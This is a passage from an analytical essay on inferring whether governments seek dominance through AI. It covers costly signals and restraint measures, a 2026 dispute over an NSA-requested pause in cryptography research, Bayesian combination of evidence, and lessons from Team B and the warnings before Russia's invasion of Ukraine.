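An example with invented numbers shows why sunk costs and installment costs fail as signals of restraint. Suppose a state has a one-in-ten chance of gaining an advantage worth 1,000 units to an expansionist government, and that rivals will deny it the chance if it looks aggressive. The chance is worth 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 units, so an expansionist state will accept any sunk cost below 100 to look restrained. If reassuring gestures cost it 60 units, it still gains 40 on average, so observers can't tell from the gestures whether the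 state is expansionist.

Demanding a bigger sacrifice doesn't help. Suppose looking aggressive would also start a war that leaves either kind of state 50 worse off. The expansionist will now accept a loss of up to 150 to avoid suspicion, but the security seeker will accept only up to 50. Any loss large enough to deter the expansionist would therefore also deter the security seeker. The chip inspections described earlier differ because they hurt an expansionist state more than a security seeker.

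Once the state holds the advantage, the odds of gaining it no longer matter. Using the advantage brings 1,000 units, so an expansionist state will break any promise whose penalty is below 1,000. It could sign a promise with a penalty of 900 and later gain 100 by breaking it. A penalty above 1,000 would deter it, but only if the loss still mattered as much when the time came. If the country had become so rich that money mattered a fifth as much to it, losing a deposit once worth 1,200 units to it would count as a loss of only 240.

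A large enough penalty restrains a state without revealing its aims. In the basic model of Patell and Guest, expansionist and non-expansionist states both accept the penalty and keep the promise, so rivals are safe but can't tell which kind they face. The two kinds act differently only in the special case where an expansionist state is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight early. The penalty must then exceed the prize by at least the losses from that war. If the prize is worth 1,000 units and the losses are 300, the penalty must be at least 1,300.

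Rivals don't need certainty, however. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 units if the leader gained the advantage and turned aggressive, and 300 units if it fought a preventive war. If the rival is sure the leader will gain the advantage, it does better to attack once it sees more than a 30 percent chance that the leader will turn aggressive. If it sees only a 10 percent chance that the leader will gain the advantage, its expected loss from waiting is at most 100 units, so it does better to wait even if it is sure the leader would turn aggressive. Patell and Guest argue that real governments are closer to the second position. If so, modest reassurance may be enough to prevent a war, though it could not persuade a rival that believed it was about to lose everything.

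### The measures they propose

Diplomacy is the easiest measure and the weakest, because a state can claim peaceful aims whether or not it has them. Regular meetings do help with the type shift problem, since a government can notice when the other side's aims begin to change. Washington could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, but this would reassure other states only while those officials stayed in office.

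A second group of measures concerns the AI systems themselves. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Officials could add public procedures for changing those rules and require an audit whenever someone removes one. Special chips might stop certain capabilities from running at all, but could take several years to develop.

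Patell and Guest also want Congress to have more control over surprise attacks. One earlier bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. That definition would not cover a disarming attack that AI systems might carry out in an afternoon without any soldiers. Presidents can also leave most members of Congress uninformed about covert action, and the defence secretary can limit reports on the most secret weapons programmes to a handful of legislators. Congress could close both gaps for weapons that AI helped to design, but a new rule about such weapons may convince rivals that the weapons are nearly ready.

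The most ambitious measures, *foreclosure guarantees*, would make trampling impossible or nearly impossible. The United States could build only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them, but nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. Other governments would also need to check that no secret system existed and that the safe systems would not help build unsafe successors.

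Three further ideas are speculative:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked anyone. An attacker would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Both sides would have reason to fool the sensors, so a simpler limit, such as a missile that switches itself off over foreign territory, may be easier to trust.
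- **Automatic degradation.** An American first strike would trigger the loss of important American assets, such as power to military data centres. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them. European governments used that clause in 2025.

Patell and Guest concede that no American government would accept such limits today, but observers can still use their proposals as a list of things to look for.

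| Measure | What an outsider could observe | Value as evidence of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to respect sovereignty | Speeches and joint statements | Very low |
| Published rules for government AI | The text, and any quiet removal of limits | Low, higher with outside audits |
| Limits on surprise attack and covert action | Laws, and whether leaders obey them | Moderate where courts and legislators are independent |
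| Chips held abroad | Their number, location and legal control | High if losing them would really hurt |
| Weapons that cannot strike first | Inspection of the weapons and of the rest of the arsenal | High, but nobody can yet verify it |

Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have adopted the last two, but peaceful states have not adopted them either, so their absence is almost no evidence of either government's aims. Removing an existing limit is more informative. A government that withdrew from the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, for example, would have to explain what it wanted to be free to do.

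### A test case: the cryptography pause

In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, became the subject of a dispute about state control. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

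VandeHei (2026) confirmed in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked for a pause, but wrote that it was unclear whether every laboratory had complied. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA denied reports that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

In their joint statement of 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published, the companies say they promptly told the government about the weaknesses and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They also defend the research, announce no pause, and endorse the argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

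The reported request fits state control and secrecy, two of the four signs of a bid for dominance. It could also come from alarm alone, since any government would worry about a method for breaking the codes its own banks use. If 80 percent of governments seeking dominance would make such a request, and 70 percent of other governments would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.14. The request would then raise a 20 percent chance that the government seeks dominance to about 22 percent.

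The NSA's public warning is better evidence. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that on 2 December the agency announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in use. It urged everyone to move to newer encryption. Rivals could read the warning too, and every foreign ministry that upgrades becomes harder for the NSA to spy on, so an agency that put attack first would have had reason to keep quiet. The NSA has kept quiet before, when it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before warning the company in 2017.

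If 40 percent of governments seeking dominance would issue such a warning, compared with 80 percent of others, the warning alone would lower the chance that this government seeks dominance from 20 percent to 11 percent. But rumours were already spreading, and Chinese laboratories might have found the same weaknesses, so keeping them secret may have offered little advantage. That would make a government seeking dominance more likely to issue the warning. If 60 percent of such governments would do so, the chance falls only to about 16 percent.

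The episode revealed more about how Washington controls AI than about its aims abroad. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The September accord therefore gave an incomplete picture, and American frontier AI companies are less independent of the state than they looked. Officials seem to be checking models rather than choosing what companies build, which is closer to safety regulation than to a Manhattan Project. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said cooperation with the companies was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security", a statement consistent with almost any motive.

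The discoveries also bear on Fearon's argument, because he expected strong encryption to help protect nuclear command systems. The companies say the discoveries do not affect the newest encryption standards. Fearon also suggested printed tables of random codes, and no mathematical discovery can break a truly random code that its users keep secret and use only once.

Better evidence about American aims should come after the upgrade. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, though other organisations will take longer. Once most users have upgraded, the government will have much less defensive reason to hide the findings. Letting the companies publish their methods then would make the security explanation more plausible. If the government instead keeps the methods secret and continues to direct the research, it may be reading the messages of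 countries that were slow to upgrade.

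## Combining the evidence and avoiding known errors

An analyst who wants a single judgment has to combine the evidence about territory, chips, votes, AI programmes and whether Washington keeps the encryption findings secret. The arithmetic takes a minute, and most mistakes happen before it, when people choose the numbers.

### Five signs and one judgment

The imaginary state from earlier again starts with a 20 percent chance of being expansionist, or odds of 1 to 4. An analyst makes five observations and gives each a likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst can multiply these ratios if the observations are independent, meaning that someone who already knew the state's aims could not use one observation to predict another.

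| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Military AI spending rises | 1.1 | 0.275 | 22% |
| The state builds a garrison on disputed land | 3 | 0.825 | 45% |
| It lets foreign inspectors into its largest AI data centres | 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| It orders foreign companies to follow its chip export rules | 2 | 0.825 | 45% |
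| It walks out of talks on an AI treaty | 2 | 1.65 | 62% |

Suppose the analyst then learns that one new trade minister ordered both the export rules and the walkout. An expansionist state is twice as likely as any other to appoint such a minister, but whoever held the job would have done both things. The export rules and the walkout are therefore evidence of a single appointment, and their combined ratio should be 2 instead of 4. This lowers the result from 62 percent to 45 percent.

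Real cases usually lie in between. The ratio for the walkout should compare how likely it was in each kind of state, given that the export rules already existed. If those probabilities are 70 percent for expansionist states and 50 percent for others, the ratio is 1.4 and the result is 54 percent.

In the AI competition, several pieces of evidence often share a cause. A single American restriction may lead Beijing to require export licenses for a mineral, fund a chip plant and publish a dozen hostile editorials. A president's preference for hard bargaining may explain a tariff, a territorial demand and a treaty withdrawal. An analyst who treats each of these as independent evidence will become far too confident.

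The starting probability matters as much. If it is 5 percent, all five observations raise it only to 26 percent, or to 15 percent if the minister is counted once. Two careful people who agree about every observation can therefore still reach different conclusions about the state. Publishing the combined ratio, 6.6 in the table, lets readers apply it to their own starting probability.

History is only a rough guide to that starting point. Five of the League of Nations' 63 members, or about 8 percent, were counted earlier as expansionists. But four of those five were among the era's seven great powers, which would suggest a starting probability above 50 percent for a great power. The great powers resemble the United States and China more closely than the full membership does, but there were only seven of them, and the sample comes from an unusually violent decade.

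### Stating the result

In the 1970s Samuel Wilson, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters do (Marchio, *If the Weatherman Can*). American intelligence agencies now share a scale, set out in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), in which "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55, and "likely" means 55 to 80. On this scale, a 62 percent chance that the imaginary state is expansionist counts as "likely", and a 26 percent chance as "unlikely".

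Confidence differs from probability because it describes how good the basis for an estimate is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The American standards forbid analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. Research from the National Intelligence University describes how assessments that did this confused senior officials. A report on the imaginary state might read: "There is a roughly even chance that this state is expansionist. We have low confidence in this judgment, because two of the signs may have the same cause and a reasonable starting probability could be as low as 5 percent." The analysts should add that other defensible choices give results from 15 to 62 percent, and say which new facts would change the estimate.

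Most officials would also do well to be less certain. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 58 percent of the time. They were especially prone to believing claims that turned out to be wrong. Two minutes of training made them noticeably less overconfident.

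These were quick survey answers, and finished assessments may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Still, a claim like "this state wants dominance" is easy to accept when it is false. Heuer's advice to report the probability of every explanation helps here, provided the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

### What leaders and intelligence services notice

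The calculation assumes that people notice all the evidence in front of them. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied what they actually used in three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and tested three theses:

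- **Capabilities.** Observers infer a rival's aims from the size of its armed forces and from changes in them.
- **Behaviour.** They infer its aims from costly acts, such as invading a weaker country or signing a binding arms treaty.
- **Selective attention.** Leaders trust their own theories and vivid impressions, above all from personal meetings, while intelligence services rely on what they measure best, which is usually weapons.

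Her own selective attention thesis fitted the record best. In 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia defeat Somalia. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, saw this as part of a larger design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was exploiting an opening. Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and then decided the Soviets were expansionist. He took the invasion personally because he believed he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had reached an understanding in Vienna that June. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

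None of the three men cited the Soviet arms build-up to explain his view. The American intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet aims, but they all argued almost entirely from Soviet military strength.

Personal meetings had a strong effect in the other cases too. After talking to Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain described him as "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev through their meetings. Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti (2016) in *Q&A* that Reagan essentially ignored intelligence reports that Gorbachev was only playing for time. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never changed his mind about Soviet expansionism, even after Gorbachev had made major concessions.

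Yarhi-Milo did not test whether any of these judgments were correct, which would have required establishing what German and Soviet leaders intended, so her study can't show that counting weapons is better than trusting impressions. Chamberlain and Reagan used much the same method, and most historians think it misled Chamberlain and served Reagan well. Counting could mislead too. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. All three cases concern democracies judging dictatorships, so they reveal little about how Beijing judges Washington.

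Having a group make the judgment instead of one person may not help. In a large experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less when they received new information.

### Team B and Soviet aims

In 1976 the US government tried to improve its estimates by giving the evidence to a rival team. A presidential advisory board was unhappy with the CIA's assessment of Soviet nuclear forces and wanted outsiders to repeat the work. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* reports that William Colby opposed the idea when he was CIA director, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it that May.

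The best-known of the outside panels, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. It accused the CIA of relying on technical data about weapons without asking what Moscow wanted them for, and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders were "first and foremost offensively rather than defensively minded" (quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*).

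Some of the panel's reasoning could not be proved wrong. The panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a way to track submarines by means other than sound, yet it suggested that such systems might already be in secret use. The Soviets could have been hiding them, but if analysts count finding nothing as a sign that a system works, no search can lower their estimate of Soviet capability.

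Later evidence supported the panel's claims that Soviet forces had been growing and that weapons counts alone reveal little about aims. But the growth in Soviet arms production was already slowing when the panel wrote. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by 1984, and it had fewer than half that number. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, later studied Soviet documents. *The Soviet Missile Threat* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2008) quotes his conclusion that the main cause of the build-up was the inertia of the arms industry, which nobody had the means to restrain. He adds that the programmes were not benign and that Moscow wanted at least parity with the United States. Of the five explanations, domestic politics is closest to his account of the main cause, and it is easy to overlook when analysts consider only whether a state's mindset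 is offensive or defensive.

The US Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the exercise without judging who was right about the Soviet Union. Its report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, accepts that outside review was legitimate and that some of the criticisms were valid, but objects that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of opinion. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends Team B, arguing that American agencies still have some of the faults it identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation. That may well be true, but a fair criticism of the CIA did not make the panel's own answer correct. A better panel would have included people who disagreed with one another as well as with the agency.

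### The warning about Ukraine

American and British intelligence services did much better in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) traces how they did it. Troops near the border could have been a bluff, and Russia had massed troops there the previous spring without invading. Preparations that a bluff did not need were stronger evidence. Units that had gone to Belarus for an exercise stayed there with large stocks of ammunition, and Russia moved medical supplies, including blood, towards the border. Donated blood keeps for only a few weeks, so moving it makes little sense unless commanders expect casualties soon.

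Others saw the same build-up but reached a different conclusion. French military intelligence thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost", as France's top general later put it, and that Russia had other options. Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv when the invasion began, and special forces reportedly had to get him out. President Volodymyr Zelensky believed the build-up was psychological pressure, and Ukrainian planners thought the forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. Three days before the attack, Ukraine's defence minister was still saying it was not imminent, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

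The United States and its allies had similar evidence, but American spies had learned about Russian leaders' plans in detail, and the allies saw only what Washington shared. Even so, the French and the Ukrainians had enough information to take the possibility of an invasion seriously. They discounted it mainly because they thought invading would be irrational.

Many independent experts reasoned the same way. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) found that most of the forecasts it surveyed predicted Russia would hold back because an invasion would do it too much harm. The forecasters were right about the harm but missed how willing Putin had become to take risks, and how badly he might underestimate Ukrainian resistance and Western sanctions. Driedger and Polianskii admit that they too had thought an invasion unlikely, and point out that evidence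 of these weaknesses was scarce beforehand.

The intelligence services that correctly judged Russia's intentions overestimated its abilities. They expected Russian forces to make rapid gains, and a senior Ukrainian official recalled hearing that his country would fall in four or five days. An analyst may likewise be right that a government is seeking a decisive advantage through AI but quite wrong about its chances of getting one.

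### Five errors and their checks

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Weinberger's fixed view of Moscow | Decide beforehand what would lower the estimate |
| Mirror-imaging, or assuming that others reason as you do | French doubts about an invasion | Find out what costs and benefits the other government expects |
| Reading capability as intent | The British chiefs of staff in 1938 | Estimate the two separately |
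| Treating a government as one mind | Soviet arms production | Ask who made the decision and who could have stopped it |
| Double standards | Crowe's list of German acquisitions | Swap the country names |

A person can hold a strong opinion without *confirmation bias* if they adjust it when contrary evidence appears. Someone who is 95 percent sure that a state is expansionist, and then sees a concession with a likelihood ratio of 0.25, should still be 83 percent sure, but no longer 95. Deciding beforehand what evidence would change the estimate works only if that evidence would appear in time. In 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he was disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it abandoned its naval agreement with Britain. Germany did so in April 1939, six weeks after it had occupied Prague.

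Putting yourself in the other side's place, the usual remedy for *mirror-imaging*, can backfire, as Abbe (2026) explains in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph. People who already feel threatened may become more suspicious, and Americans in particular tend to project their own point of view. Abbe recommends seeking information about how the rival sees things and testing assumptions against it. This requires people who know the rival's language and country. Before the invasion of Ukraine, it would have meant asking what Putin believed about Ukrainian resistance and whether anyone around him dared to correct him.

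*Inferring intent from capability* can become circular. During the Cold War, American analysts sometimes predicted Soviet forces from assumed Soviet aims, then used the predictions as evidence of those aims. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that Beijing wants a decisive advantage in AI may infer that it has large secret computing centres, then cite the centres as proof of that aim.

A foreigner who assumed in 1978 that the American government had a single view could have thought it hard-line after listening to Brzezinski or soft after listening to Vance. But knowing who made a decision doesn't settle what it shows about the state's aims, because the rest of the government may adopt the result, as Japanese cabinets did after the army seized Manchuria.

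Analysts can check for *double standards* by asking whether they would describe a rival country's similar action in the same way. An American analyst who would have called it coercion if Beijing had cited security and cut foreign customers off from a leading Chinese AI model in June 2026 should say the same about Washington's restriction on Anthropic's models. Likewise, a Chinese analyst who calls American rules for foreign data centres hegemonic should use the same word for Beijing's warning to other countries not to pass restricted goods to Japan.

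The verdict can justifiably change after the swap if the cases differ in more than the name. The analyst should then write down the difference and apply it to both states. For example, if talk of dominance became as common in China as it is in the United States, it would mean as little from a Chinese official as from an American politician. People in powerful states may need this check most. *The Damocles Delusion* presents evidence from surveys and American Cold War documents that feeling powerful makes people see more threat from others.

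### How sure a government needs to be

If a government misses a real bid for dominance, its rival may grow stronger while the government waits, as Germany did after taking Czechoslovakia's arms factories. A government can also raise a false alarm and punish a state that was only afraid, and that state may then arm, retaliate and become an enemy.

A missed threat usually becomes obvious eventually, but the security dilemma can hide a false alarm. When a wrongly suspected state retaliates out of fear, its retaliation looks like proof of ambition. Governments therefore probably notice their false alarms less often than their missed threats, and learn less from them.

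How sure a government should be before it acts depends on what it plans to do. A measure is better than doing nothing when the probability that the state is expansionist is above this threshold:

threshold = harm if the state is not expansionist / (harm if it is not + benefit if it is)

The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Harm if the state is not expansionist | Benefit if it is | Threshold |
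|---|---|---|---|
| Find other suppliers of chips and minerals | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| Stop all chip sales to the state | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Attack its AI data centres | 600 | 400 | 60% |

Finding other suppliers makes sense at every estimate in the worked example, even the lowest, 15 percent. Stopping chip sales makes sense at 45 percent but not at 26. Only the 62 percent estimate would justify an attack, and the analyst reached it by counting one minister's decisions twice, an error that could help start a war.

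A measure that crosses the threshold may still be worse than another option. At 62 percent, the attack is worth 0.62 × 400 − 0.38 × 600, or 20 units on average, while finding other suppliers is worth 114. The attack is also much harder to undo if the estimate is wrong.

The warning about Ukraine led to different decisions partly because the risks of acting on it differed. Britain could send anti-tank weapons before the invasion at little risk to itself. Zelensky had more to lose from alarming the public, since talk of war was already hurting Ukraine's economy, by more than $15 billion on one estimate. He had good reason to want more certainty before doing so, but less reason to delay quiet military preparations.

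People who agree about the probabilities can still disagree about what to do. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of such a split among American officials during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The hawks preferred the option most likely to remove the Soviet missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted to make nuclear catastrophe as unlikely as possible, even if their option was less effective.

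It is safer for analysts to report the probability as they see it and describe the consequences of being wrong separately, and for leaders to choose the threshold for acting. If analysts raise the probability because they fear missing a threat, a leader who lowers the threshold for the same reason unknowingly counts the danger twice. Analysts still have to decide when to issue a warning. Gustafson and colleagues explain that leaders stop listening if analysts warn too readily, but that it may be too late to act if analysts wait for certainty. American officials had named 20 January and 16 February 2022 as possible dates for the invasion of Ukraine, and both passed without an invasion.
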